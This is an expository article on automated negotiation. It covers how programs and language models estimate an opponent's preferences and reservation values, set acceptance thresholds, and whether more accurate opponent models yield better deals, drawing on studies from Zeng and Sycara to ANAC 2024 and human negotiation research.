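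Suppose the buyer has now conceded as far as it is willing to go and repeats its offer of €120,000 and 2 weeks ten more times. The count for €120,000 rises to 11, while the two lower prices still have one each. The program therefore gives €120,000 a value of 1 and €100,000 a value of 0.09, which wrongly implies that the buyer would rather pay more. The weights also become less accurate. Neither issue changes during the repetitions, so both scores rise by 1, and the weights move to 0.53 and 0.47. Tunalı and colleagues found the same effect in experiments, where all the estimated weights converged to the same number when an opponent repeated an offer for long enough.

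An opponent may also make its late concessions on the issue it cares about most. A buyer that has already lowered its demands might offer €100,000 with delivery in 6 weeks, and then €100,000 with delivery in 10 weeks. The price stays the same, so the program raises the price weight, although the buyer has given up more than half of its remaining utility by accepting later delivery.

These errors arise because the program treats late offers as equally strong evidence of what the opponent likes as early ones. According to Pocola (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, another popular frequency method, the Smith model, assumes that every offer has maximal utility for the opponent. In the Bayesian calculation, this assumption would keep the target at 1 throughout, so the offer of €100,000 and 6 weeks would make the seller 99% sure that the buyer's price weight was 0.7,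 however late it came.

Pocola measured how much this assumption reduced accuracy, using the correlation between estimated and true utilities over all possible deals (1 is a perfect match). Against a program that conceded quickly, the Smith model began to lose accuracy after about 30 offers. Pocola also tested a perceptron, a simple learned model that needs an estimate of each offer's utility to the opponent. Its average correlation against the fast conceder was 0.77 when it assumed that every offer had maximal utility, and 0.84 when Pocola gave it the true utilities. Against opponents that conceded evenly, late or hardly at all, the true utilities raised the correlation by at most 0.03.

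An opponent that concedes also makes more varied offers, which gives a program more to learn from. In Pocola's tests, the fast conceder proposed 1.64% of the possible deals on average, and the most stubborn opponent proposed 0.08%. The Smith model was more accurate on average against the fast conceder (0.75 versus 0.69), even though its accuracy declined after 30 offers.

Tunalı and colleagues tried to make the counts more robust. Their program divides the opponent's offers into blocks and tests statistically whether the mix of options on each issue has changed from one block to the next. It raises the weight of an unchanged issue only if the opponent seems to have conceded on another, so repeating one offer no longer makes the weights more equal. The increase shrinks as the deadline approaches, when concessions on important issues are more likely.

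Tunalı and colleagues limit the effect of repetition on option values by adding 1 to every count and raising the result to a power γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.25, the estimated value of €100,000 in the example would be 0.64 rather than 0.09. The program would still wrongly rank €120,000 first, but the error would have less influence on its offers. They report that their method estimates both issue weights and option values better than the HardHeaded version does.

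A program that meets the same opponent repeatedly can also learn when that opponent tends to concede. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a program that did this in a 2022 competition. After each negotiation, it splits the list of the opponent's offers in half. If the second half contains more distinct offers than the first, it splits the second half and repeats the test. An opponent that passes five times has probably saved its new offers for the last 3% or so of the negotiation, and ChargingBoul plans to concede equally late in their next one.

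ChargingBoul estimates preferences with a frequency model. It came second in the competition on its own average utility, 0.001 behind the winner, but this doesn't show how much the frequency model contributed. ChargingBoul uses what it learns about timing only to plan its own concessions, but the same information could be used to estimate how much the opponent valued each offer it made.

### Using records of earlier negotiations

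Records of negotiations with other people can replace some of the assumptions. The survey by Baarslag and colleagues describes a method by Coehoorn and Jennings, who used a database of past negotiations to learn which issue weights usually accompany a given change between successive offers. When a new opponent changes its offer by a similar amount, the program looks up the likely weights. The method requires records of negotiations over the same issues and an opponent that concedes in a similar way to the earlier negotiators.

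Most of these methods also assume additive utility and so ignore dependencies between issues. According to the survey, Robu and colleagues handled such dependencies with a graph that links two items when the value of one depends on the other. Each offer strengthens the links between the items it contains and weakens the others. The graph starts from an approximation of the buyer's preferences, which a program can derive from anonymous records of other buyers.

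### Adding what the parties say

People and language models explain their offers, and an explanation can reveal a preference that would take many offers to infer. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extended the Bayesian method to include such statements. A language model converts the conversation into signals, each with a target (an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options) and a stance ("prefer" or "oppose"). If the buyer in the machine sale says that its workshop is idle, the signal might have delivery as its target and "prefer" as its stance.

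The likelihood of a signal comes from Luce's choice rule, which says that the probability of choosing an item is its share of the total value. The probability that a party expresses a preference for issue x under hypothesis h is therefore

P(prefers x | h) = wₓ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The program multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the offer and the likelihood of the signal. Suppose the seller in the machine sale is already 95% sure that the buyer's price weight is 0.7. The buyer then says that delivery is its main concern, a statement with a likelihood of 0.3 if the price weight is 0.7, and 0.7 if the price weight is 0.3. The probability of the first hypothesis falls only to about 90%, and it would take four such statements to bring it below 50%. If the seller became this confident by misreading an offer, a plain statement from the buyer may therefore not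 be enough to correct the mistake.

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the offer and the signal are independent given the preferences. This is doubtful because Konishi and colleagues instructed the language model to infer signals from the proposed deals as well as from what the parties say. If a signal only restates an offer, the program counts the same evidence twice. In the worked update, counting the offer twice would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 95% to 99.8%.

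They tested the method in a simulated negotiation over a sports facility. The developer led the talks, and the other five parties were the Department of Tourism, an environmental league, a labour union, neighbouring cities and the mayor. The parties bargained for 24 rounds over infrastructure, ecological protection, employment rules, federal funding and compensation. Of the 720 possible deals, only 3 were acceptable to all six parties, and 21 were acceptable to at least five, including the developer and the Department of Tourism, which both had a veto.

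GPT-4.1 played all the parties. Konishi and colleagues compared their method with a Bayesian model that used only offers, and with direct estimation, in which GPT-4.1 itself estimated the other parties' scores. They ran 500 negotiations for each version, in which either the developer alone or all six parties made estimates. The error in the last column is the mean squared difference between the developer's estimates and the true scores of each option.

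| Method | Full agreement, developer estimates | Full agreement, all estimate | At least five parties agree, all estimate | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers and talk | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 159 |
| Offers only | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 189 |
| Direct estimation | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 163 |

Without any explicit estimation, all six parties agreed in 37% of the runs. The Bayesian methods clearly did better, but the evidence that talk helped them reach agreement is weaker. When all parties made estimates, talk raised the rate of full agreement from 56% to 62%, a difference of about two standard errors. When only the developer made estimates, talk made almost no difference to that rate. In both cases, agreement among at least five parties was slightly less common with talk.

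Most of the improvement in the estimates came from one party. With talk, the error for the environmental league fell from 324 to 201, while the error for the mayor rose from 112 to 159. Excluding the league, the average error fell only from 155 to 149. The league cares about two of the five issues, with weights of 0.45 and 0.55. If Konishi and colleagues converted rankings into weights as Hindriks and Tykhonov did, no issue could have a weight above 1/3, so their model could not represent the league's preferences exactly.

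Direct estimation had a lower error than the offers-only method (163 against 189), yet it led to full agreement far less often when all parties used it (0.32 against 0.56). Konishi and colleagues suggest that their own method did well because its accuracy was similar for all parties. Differences in accuracy between parties cannot explain the poor result of direct estimation, because its errors had a narrower range (96 to 238) than those of the offers-only method (112 to 324).

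Mean squared error may be a poor measure of what a negotiator needs. Konishi and colleagues publish the true scores, and guessing 10 points for every option of every party would also give a mean squared error of about 189. By this measure, the offers-only method was no better than a guess that uses no information about preferences, but it may still have ranked the options correctly while getting the size of the scores wrong.

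Alternatively, the offers may have hardly affected the estimates. Konishi and colleagues set σ to 1.0 without stating the scale of the utilities. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, an offer like the one in the worked update would raise a hypothesis's probability only from 50% to 51%.

Their method also assumes that the parties' statements are broadly truthful. If the union pretended to care about compensation so it could trade it away later, the program would treat the pretence as evidence of the union's preferences. Konishi and colleagues suggest that a future version could give less weight to statements that don't fit a party's offers. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a language-model negotiator that makes a similar check. It asks about the other side's preferences early, compares its inferences with the other side's behaviour and revises them after new statements.

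### Models trained on whole conversations

A language model can also estimate preferences from an entire conversation, without splitting it into signals. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) tests this on CaSiNo, a collection of conversations in which two people divide packages of food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranks the three goods, so there are six possible rankings. At every turn, an 8-billion-parameter language model scores how well the conversation so far fits each ranking, and a program converts the scores into probabilities.

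Cui and Lin evaluated the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each ranking's predicted probability and its true value (1 for the correct ranking, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better, and giving all six rankings equal probability scores 0.139. Over 1,054 turns from 150 conversations, their method scored 0.085. A version that used keyword matching scored 0.134, so most of the improvement came from statements that keyword matching could not interpret.

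When the model scored each new statement separately and the program multiplied the results, the best score was 0.176, worse than assigning equal probabilities. A remark such as "I could live with that" means little without the offer it answers. The method of Konishi and colleagues also multiplies the likelihoods of separate signals, but its language model reads the whole conversation before extracting them, and a fixed formula gives the likelihoods, so this result doesn't refute their method.

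Other neural models learn from conversations in which the researchers know the true rankings. Cui and Lin trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with models that Chawla and colleagues published in 2022. Their model scored 76 out of 100 for identifying the other person's top priority, while the best earlier model scored 70. The earlier models had only about 125 million parameters, so the gain may come from size alone.

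A model can also pick the right ranking fairly often and still give bad probabilities. Cui and Lin trained a model on the true rankings, and it gave the correct ranking the highest probability in 45% of turns, compared with the 17% expected from chance. But its Brier score was poor (0.163) because it was too confident when it was wrong. A program that used these probabilities to weigh possible deals would take risks that the evidence doesn't justify.

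Cui and Lin also trained a language model to write down its probabilities for the other person's preferences before choosing what to do. These probabilities were informative, with a Brier score of 0.114. But when the researchers replaced them with false ones that gave complete certainty to a wrong ranking, the model changed its action or offer in only 1.8% of turns. It had learned to report an estimate and to negotiate, but its choices barely depended on the estimate.

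## How a negotiator sets and revises its own acceptance threshold

An estimate of the other side's preferences can improve a deal only if it changes what the negotiator offers or accepts. A negotiator should refuse an offer when it expects to do better by continuing, so its acceptance threshold should depend on what it thinks the other side will still agree to.

Suppose the seller in the machine sale offers the even split, €110,000 and 6 weeks, which is worth 0.5 to the original buyer. The buyer believes it has an 80% chance of getting €120,000 and 2 weeks later, which would be worth 0.7. If the talks fail, it buys the used machine, worth 0.3. Refusing is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the buyer should refuse. The buyer then hears that the seller has found another customer, and it lowers its estimate to 40%. Refusing is now worth only 0.46, so the buyer should accept.

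If p is the probability of a later deal, u the expected utility of that deal and r the reservation value, the acceptance threshold is

p·u + (1 − p)·r

The news about the other customer changed p and lowered the threshold. It didn't change r, because the used machine was still for sale at the same price. If someone else bought the used machine and the buyer had no other alternative, r would fall to 0 and the threshold to 0.28. A reservation value should change only when the alternatives change. A buyer that lowered its reservation value because the seller was stubborn could end up with a deal worse than the used machine.

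### Lowering demands as the deadline approaches

Many programs don't calculate p and u at all, and simply demand less as time passes. The standard formula comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*. Their model grew out of a project in which programs bargained over services inside British Telecom, such as designing a network for a customer. A buyer's price offer at time t is

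price(t) = P_min + α(t)·(P_max − P_min)

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)·(t/T)^(1/β)

P_max is the buyer's reservation price, T is its deadline, and κ determines its opening offer. At the deadline α equals 1, so the buyer offers its reservation price. The parameter β controls how early the buyer concedes. A buyer with β below 1 follows a style called Boulware and concedes only near the end, while a buyer with β above 1 is called a Conceder and gives up most of its demands at the start.

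The same curve can set the utility a program demands from a whole deal. For the original buyer, with a reservation value of 0.3 and κ = 0, the demand is 1 − 0.7·(t/T)^(1/β).

| Share of time used | β = 0.2 (Boulware) | β = 1 | β = 5 (Conceder) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the model of Faratin and colleagues, a program accepts an offer that is worth more to it than the counter-offer it is about to make, so the curve that determines its counter-offers also sets its acceptance threshold. An offer worth 0.5 becomes acceptable to the Conceder after 19% of the available time, to the buyer with β = 1 after 71%, and to the Boulware buyer after 93%.

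Faratin and colleagues also describe rules that respond to things other than time. A buyer can concede more slowly when it is talking to many suppliers, since it depends less on each of them. It can also imitate the seller, for example by raising its offer by about 5% after the seller cuts its price by 5%. A program may combine several rules by taking a weighted average of the prices they produce, and it can shift the weights as the deadline approaches.

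None of these rules requires an estimate of what the other side would accept. In the machine sale, the buyer can get at most 0.7 without pushing the seller below its reservation value. A Boulware buyer with β = 0.2 demands more than that for the first 84% of the time, so the seller has to refuse every offer it makes during that period. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues note in *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information* that time-based concession strategies are typically heuristic, and they derive concession curves that are optimal against particular kinds of acceptance rule.

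### Learning the other side's reservation price

A buyer that knows the lowest price a supplier would accept can judge much better what it can still get. Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, built a program that estimates this limit from the supplier's offers. They call it the threshold of acceptability, although a supplier may refuse offers above it while still hoping for more.

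In their example, the buyer thinks that the supplier's reservation price is either $100 or $90, with equal probability. It also knows that suppliers in this business usually ask for about 17% more than their reservation price. The supplier asks for $117. The buyer gives this a probability of 0.30 if the reservation price is $100 and 0.05 if it is $90. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $100 rises to

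(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 85.7%

The buyer offers its average estimate of the supplier's reservation price. That average rose from $95.00 to $98.57 after the supplier's offer, so the buyer raises its own offer by $3.57.

Offering the average is a poor way to use this estimate. A supplier with a reservation price of $100 would refuse $98.57, and a supplier with a reservation price of $90 would have taken $8.57 less. If the buyer could make only one more offer, and the supplier would accept anything at or above its reservation price, the buyer should offer either $90 or $100. Suppose the item is worth $105 to the buyer, so that its own reservation price is $105 both before and after the supplier's offer. Before the supplier's offer, offering $90 has an expected gain of 0.5 × 15 = $7.50 and offering $100 has a certain gain of $5, so the buyer should offer $90. After the supplier's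 offer, the expected gain from offering $90 is only about $2.14, so the buyer should offer $100.

Zeng and Sycara tested learning in simulated haggling over a price between 0 and 100. They drew the supplier's reservation price from 0 to 49 and the buyer's from 50 to 100, so a deal was always possible. Programs that didn't learn changed their price by 1.5% at a time and accepted any offer better than their own reservation price. Programs that learned started with an optimistic estimate of the other side's reservation price, updated it after every offer, and chose their offers using both this estimate and their own reservation price.

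The researchers ran 500 negotiations for each combination and measured joint utility, which is the buyer's share of the total gain multiplied by the supplier's share. Its maximum is 0.25, reached when they split the gain equally. When both programs learned, joint utility averaged 0.22 and negotiations took an average of 24 proposals. The averages were 0.18 and 34 proposals when neither learned, and 0.15 and 28 proposals when only the buyer learned.

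When two parties bargain only over a price, the total gain is fixed and joint utility measures how evenly they divide it. The lower joint utility with one learner therefore reflects a less even split, not a failure of learning. If every deal had the same split, a joint utility of 0.22 would correspond to about 67:33, and 0.15 to about 82:18. Zeng and Sycara found that the buyer did better as the only learner than when both learned. When neither learned, the price didn't consistently favour either side, so learning probably helped the buyer at the supplier's expense.

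The size of these effects is uncertain, because the published rules don't seem to produce the published figures. If two programs that don't learn start at opposite ends of the range and move by one or two units at a time, the first offer that either accepts must be within about two units of its own reservation price. The other program would then get almost all the gain, and joint utility would usually be far below 0.18. In any case, a negotiator that accepts the first offer above its reservation value does poorly against an opponent that concedes slowly.

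Zeng and Sycara also argue that a learner does at least as well in the long run as a program that doesn't learn. Their argument concerns an endlessly repeated game and assumes that the learner's initial beliefs don't rule out what the opponent is actually doing. They acknowledge that real negotiations rarely meet this condition and may end before the estimate becomes accurate.

### When to stop waiting for a better offer

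A negotiator that can predict the range of future offers can calculate its threshold exactly by solving an optimal stopping problem. *What to Bid and When to Stop* illustrates this kind of problem with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who wrote in 1613 about choosing a wife from eleven candidates and had to decide about each before meeting the next.

*Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) treats the utility of each incoming offer as random. The opponent chooses its offers deliberately, but if it doesn't know the negotiator's preferences, it can't control how much those offers are worth to the negotiator. In a 2011 competition, only 25% of the programs' moves gave the other side a better offer than the previous one, and the best offer sometimes came in the middle of a negotiation.

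Let vⱼ be the utility a negotiator can expect if it refuses the current offer with j offers still to come. It should accept an offer worth at least vⱼ. Assume that every future offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, that the negotiator cannot go back to an offer it has refused, and that ending without a deal is worth 0, so v₀ = 0.

The next offer falls below the next threshold, vⱼ₋₁, with probability vⱼ₋₁. The negotiator then refuses it and can expect vⱼ₋₁ from the remaining offers. Otherwise it accepts, and the accepted offer is worth halfway between vⱼ₋₁ and 1 on average. Adding the two cases gives

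vⱼ = vⱼ₋₁ · vⱼ₋₁ + (1 − vⱼ₋₁) · (1 + vⱼ₋₁)/2 = ½ + ½·vⱼ₋₁²

With one offer to come, the threshold is 0.5, the average value of that offer. With two to come, it is ½ + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625. The table also shows the thresholds for a negotiator with a reservation value of 0.3 (starting from v₀ = 0.3) and for offers that range only from 0 to 0.6.

| Offers still to come | Offers 0 to 1, no alternative | Offers 0 to 1, reservation value 0.3 | Offers 0 to 0.6, no alternative |
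| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.649 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.710 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.445 |

The reservation value affects the threshold most near the deadline. It raises the threshold by 0.045 when one offer is still to come, but by only 0.015 when three are, because the negotiator is less likely to end up with its alternative when more offers remain.

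With more time, the negotiator can be very demanding. The threshold is 0.861 with ten offers to come and 0.981 with a hundred. In long negotiations, a fixed threshold does almost as well as the optimal rule. Over a hundred offers, the best fixed threshold is 0.948 and yields 0.969 on average, compared with 0.981 for the optimal rule. Over two offers, the best fixed threshold yields 0.593 and the optimal rule 0.625.

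Baarslag and Hindriks tested the rule against a program that made random offers. Over ten rounds, the rule obtained an average of 86% of the total, as predicted, and it beat every program they took from the 2010 and 2011 competitions. These results confirm the calculation under its own assumptions, but the random program never reacted to the offers it received and could not accept them.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed range. Suppose the negotiator will receive four offers in all and expects them to be worth between 0 and 1, but in truth they are never worth more than 0.6. It demands 0.695 from the first offer and 0.625 from the second, so it refuses both whatever they are. It accepts the third only if it is worth more than 0.5, which has a probability of 1/6, and such an offer is worth 0.55 on average. Otherwise it has to take the fourth, worth 0.30 on average. Its expected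 utility is

1/6 × 0.55 + 5/6 × 0.30 ≈ 0.34

With the correct range, the negotiator could have expected 0.445, so the mistake lowers its expected payoff by 23%. It is also unlikely to notice the mistake in time, because even if offers really did range up to 1, the first two would both be worth less than 0.6 in 36% of negotiations.

The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. A negotiator that expects at most 0.6 when offers range up to 1 accepts too early, but it still gets about 0.69 on average, 7% less than the 0.742 that was possible. This loss is smaller because the offers it accepts are often quite good, while a negotiator that demands too much often has to settle for whatever comes last.

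The rule assumes that a refused offer is gone, so it accepts too early when refused offers remain available. If the other side would still agree to its earlier proposals at the end, a negotiator that loses nothing by waiting should see all four offers and take the best, which is worth 0.8 on average.

### Forecasting the offers still to come

Most opponents change the range of their offers over time, usually by conceding. If the next offer is equally likely to be worth anything between a and b, and the threshold after it, vⱼ₋₁, lies between them, Baarslag and Hindriks's rule becomes

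vⱼ = vⱼ₋₁ + (b − vⱼ₋₁)² / (2(b − a))

If vⱼ₋₁ is above b, the negotiator will refuse the next offer, so vⱼ equals vⱼ₋₁. If vⱼ₋₁ is below a, the negotiator will accept any next offer, so vⱼ is the average of a and b.

Suppose a buyer has no alternative and three offers still to come. If it expects every offer to be worth between 0.2 and 0.6, its threshold now is about 0.48. If it expects the seller to concede, so that the ranges are 0.2 to 0.6, then 0.3 to 0.7, then 0.4 to 0.8, its threshold is about 0.61, so it should refuse the next offer whatever it is. But if the seller doesn't concede, the buyer will refuse the first two offers and take the last one, worth 0.4 on average.

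To forecast such ranges, Baarslag and Hindriks used Gaussian process regression, which fits a curve to the offers so far and gives a mean and a standard deviation for every future round. To reduce noise, they fed it only the best offer from each stretch of time. When they used the resulting normal distributions directly, the program overestimated future offers, held out too long and did relatively poorly. They then assumed that each offer could be worth anything from 0 to two standard deviations above the forecast mean. This cruder, more pessimistic version did significantly better than every other method that had no inside information about the opponent.

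The opponents in these tests conceded along fixed curves like those of Faratin and colleagues, whatever offers they received. A simple Boulware program also did surprisingly well against them, since such opponents make better offers to anyone who waits. Baarslag and Hindriks acknowledge that real opponents react to refusals and counter-offers, but their model leaves out these reactions.

Florijn, Tijdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Outcome of Ongoing Automated Negotiations*, forecast both sides' offers. Their method, PrONeg, needs only the offers made so far and the negotiator's own utility function. It works in three steps:

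1. It treats the utilities of the offers received as one time series and those of the negotiator's own offers as another. For each series it predicts a distribution for every remaining round.
2. It draws random pairs of future curves from these distributions. The negotiator's own curve usually falls and the opponent's usually rises. If they meet before the deadline, PrONeg counts an agreement at that utility. The share of pairs that meet is the estimated probability of agreement, and the meeting points give a distribution of the agreement's utility.
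3. It ranks the possible deals by how well their utility fits this distribution. An opponent model, if there is one, can remove deals that the opponent would dislike.

The second step estimates p and u, the threshold formula's two inputs besides the reservation value. A program could recalculate its threshold after every offer, although Florijn and colleagues haven't yet tested PrONeg inside a complete negotiating program.

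They evaluated the forecasts on 8,500 negotiations between programs, each with a deadline of 100 rounds and 3,072 possible deals. They cut the negotiations off after 10, 30, 50 or 70 rounds and measured the error of the predicted utility with a score that extends average absolute error to distributions. After 10 rounds, a version based on Gaussian processes had an error of 0.05 when agreement was less than 20 rounds away, and 0.13 when it was more than 70 rounds away. A naive guess, halfway between the two opening offers, had errors of 0.10 and 0.17.

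An error of 0.13 is large enough to change decisions. If the chance of agreement is 80%, it shifts the threshold by about 0.1, which is half the difference between the even split and the best deal the buyer can realistically get in the machine sale. Forecasts were also less accurate for negotiations between competition winners, which react to each other's offers, than for those between most of the programs that based their offers on time.

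Predicting failure involves a trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. Without smoothing, the Gaussian version recognised fewer than 10% of the negotiations that would fail. Smoothing over ten rounds gave the best results when the researchers allowed about 15% of the successful negotiations to be misjudged as failures. A negotiator that walks out on a false alarm loses a deal, so it should leave early only if continuing uses up time it values or its alternative may disappear. If neither applies, it can keep negotiating and fall back on its reservation value at the end.

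PrONeg identifies particular deals less well. When it had no opponent model, in 63% of cases the eventual deal was among the 15% ranked most likely, which is still about 460 deals. The share of cases rose to 77% with accurate but incomplete simulated knowledge of the opponent's preferences.

A program that uses such a forecast to set its threshold may also invalidate the forecast. PrONeg assumes that the negotiator will keep conceding as it has so far. If a favourable forecast leads the buyer to hold out for more, the buyer's later offers no longer follow the predicted curve, and the seller may respond differently. Florijn and colleagues suggest comparing forecasts for several possible concession curves, but this would require a model of how the opponent reacts to each.

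### Estimating reservation values in competition

In the 2024 Automated Negotiation League, the main thing to learn was the opponent's reservation value. Each program knew both utility functions but not this value, so it could compute the Pareto frontier before the first offer and only had to find out how far along it the opponent would concede.

A negotiator can estimate an opponent's reservation value by assuming that the opponent follows a concession curve and extending the curve to the deadline. Suppose the opponent's demand follows 1 − (1 − r)·tᵉ, where r is its reservation value, t is time running from 0 to 1 at the deadline, and e is the inverse of Faratin's β. If its offers are worth 0.9625 to it at t = 0.25 and 0.85 at t = 0.5, its concession has grown from 0.0375 to 0.15. The concession quadrupled while the time doubled, so e is 2. Then 1 − r = 0.15 / 0.5² = 0.6, and the reservation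 value is 0.4.

This calculation is very sensitive to small errors. If no deal with exactly the intended utility had existed, and the earlier offer had therefore been worth 0.97, the same method would give a reservation value of 0.25. The method also fails against an opponent that doesn't concede until the end, because there is no curve to extend.

*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 21 teams' programs waited until the last moment to concede. The rules encouraged this because delay didn't reduce the value of a deal. The teams estimated reservation values with curve fitting, linear regression, Bayesian learning and neural networks.

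The winner, Shochan, had an average score of 0.4051, ahead of UOAgent with 0.4038 and AgentRenting2024, which used a neural network, with 0.3939. Aydoğan and colleagues single out Shochan's attention to the type of scenario: if a concession would help the opponent more than it hurt Shochan, the program conceded gradually instead of waiting until the last moment. Aydoğan and colleagues don't report how accurate the reservation-value estimates were, so we can't tell from the ranking which estimation method worked best or how much good estimates contributed.

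The machine sale illustrates what a program can do with such an estimate at the last moment. Suppose the seller can make one final offer, and the buyer will accept any deal above its reservation value. If that value is below 0.35, the buyer would accept €120,000 and 6 weeks, worth 0.85 to the seller. If it is higher, but below 0.7, the buyer would accept only €120,000 and 2 weeks, worth 0.7 to the seller. A refusal leaves the seller with its alternative, worth 0.4. Let q be the probability that the buyer's reservation value is below 0.35. The seller should make the tougher offer only if

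q × 0.85 + (1 − q) × 0.4 > 0.7

which means that q must be above two thirds. If the buyer might refuse a lopsided deal as unfair even though it beats the used machine, the seller needs to be surer still.

For later competitions, the organisers planned a league in which a program negotiates with several opponents in turn and is scored on the combination of deals it makes. The value of walking away from one opponent would then include whatever the program could still get from the next ones. The program would therefore have to estimate its own reservation value as well as its opponent's, and revise its own after every deal.

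## Whether a more accurate model brings a better deal

The 2024 competition ranked programs by the utility they obtained, so its results couldn't show how much a good estimate of the opponent's preferences helped. To find out, researchers have to measure a model's accuracy (how closely it matches the opponent's true preferences) separately from its performance (the utility a negotiator obtains by using it).

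### How researchers measure accuracy

In a simulation, researchers write the opponent's utility function themselves, so they can compare the estimated and true utilities of every possible deal. The correlation between the two is 1 if they have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. The ranking distance is the share of pairs of deals that the model puts in the wrong order. The error in the Pareto frontier is the difference between the true frontier and the one a negotiator would calculate from its estimate.

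The machine sale has nine possible deals and therefore 36 pairs of deals. Suppose the seller knows how the buyer values each price and delivery date, but has to estimate the weight the buyer gives to price, which is actually 0.3. The seller's program aims for a utility of about 0.7. It again chooses between €120,000 with 2 weeks and €110,000 with 10 weeks, and sends the one it estimates the buyer will prefer.

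| Estimated price weight | Correlation | Pairs in the wrong order | Deals wrongly placed on the frontier | Offer the seller sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | €120,000, 2 weeks |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 2, plus 5 ties | 0 | €120,000, 2 weeks |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 9 | 4 | €110,000, 10 weeks |

The last estimate has the two weights the wrong way round, but its correlation is still 0.72 because the seller knows that the buyer likes low prices and early delivery. Pocola measured average correlations between 0.69 and 0.84 for frequency models and a perceptron. A model with a correlation in that range may still be wrong about which issue matters more to the buyer, which is what the negotiator needs to know.

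Any estimate below two thirds, including 0.1 and 0.5, leads to the same offer. Improving the estimate from 0.5 to the true value of 0.3 would therefore not help this seller, but improving it from 0.7 to 0.6 would raise the buyer's utility from 0.15 to 0.7 and make an agreement far more likely. No measure suits every purpose, so the survey by Baarslag and colleagues includes guidelines for choosing one for each type of opponent model.

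### Accuracy and performance in negotiating programs

In *Measuring the performance of online opponent models in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2012) compared a selection of opponent models to determine when they help in real-time negotiation. They analysed how a model's performance depends on the negotiation setting, and found that some little-studied techniques performed well.

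In the machine sale, the seller's offer changes abruptly at a price weight of two thirds, but each choice has its own threshold. Over thousands of negotiations, a negotiator with a slightly better model should get slightly more of these choices right. Average performance should therefore rise gradually with accuracy, though the average is a poor predictor of any single negotiation.

A negotiator can also do worse with a model than without one. If the seller's program chose randomly between its two packages, it would send the buyer the good offer half the time. A program that puts the price weight at 0.7 with near certainty would send the bad one every time, and a Bayesian program can reach this result if its estimate of how fast the buyer is conceding is wrong. An elaborate model also takes time to compute, which leaves less time to exchange offers in a real-time negotiation.

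More offers don't always make a model more accurate. In Pocola's tests, the Smith model began to lose accuracy after about 30 offers from an opponent that conceded quickly, so a program that uses such a model might do better to stop updating it at some point.

### People judging each other's priorities

Many of the assumptions people bring to a negotiation about the other side are wrong. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) ran two studies of how the accuracy of these assumptions relates to the results people achieve. Most participants expected the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who perceived the other side's interests accurately did better, and those who learned about them early earned more than those who learned late. Most learning happened in the first few minutes.

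One of the two errors that Thompson and Hastie distinguish is the fixed-sum error, the belief that whatever one party gains, the other must lose. In the machine sale, a seller who makes this error assumes that the buyer's price weight is 0.7, the same as the seller's own. This is the last estimate in the table.

The incompatibility error is a failure to notice that both parties want the same thing. Suppose the buyer wants the machine in week 6 because its hall is still under construction, and week 6 also suits the seller's production line best. A seller who assumes that buyers always want early delivery may offer week 2 as a favour and ask for a higher price in return. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so correcting one probably doesn't correct the other.

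A successful deal doesn't necessarily correct the incompatibility error either. *Mythical Fixed Pie*, an article in the newsletter Negotiation (2003), reports on negotiations in which the parties preferred the same outcome on two issues. 39% of the pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both wanted on at least one of these issues. Even when the parties did agree on it, they often believed they had beaten the other side.

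In a companion paper, Thompson and Hastie (1990) argue that a negotiator's initial mistakes may do little harm, and that discovering them early matters more. They analysed what people said while thinking aloud, and found six ways biased negotiators differed from more accurate ones after five minutes. For a program, this would mean that accuracy in the tenth round matters more than accuracy at the deadline, when the parties have already made most of their offers.

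These findings support the view that accurate judgement improves results, but the two could be related for other reasons. People who ask good questions may also be better at constructing trades, and would then earn more even if their knowledge contributed little. A stronger test is to give some negotiators the information and withhold it from others.

### Why people correct only one kind of mistake about the other side's limit

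In a negotiation over a single price, each negotiator has to estimate the other side's reservation price. Richard Larrick and George Wu found in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* (2007) that negotiators consistently underestimate the zone of possible agreement and therefore overestimate their share of it.

The university's account of the research, *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (Medical Xpress, 2007), describes three studies of 156 to 266 business students each. The students played buyers for a motorcycle manufacturer and sellers for a parts supplier, and spent 45 minutes negotiating the price of the parts. In the first two studies, Larrick and Wu varied the size of the zone or what each side expected the other's limit to be. In the third, they paid students for accurate estimates. In all three, the students underestimated the size of the zone. On average,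 they believed they had captured 56 to 72% of it, but the true average was 50%, because the buyer's and seller's shares add up to 100%.

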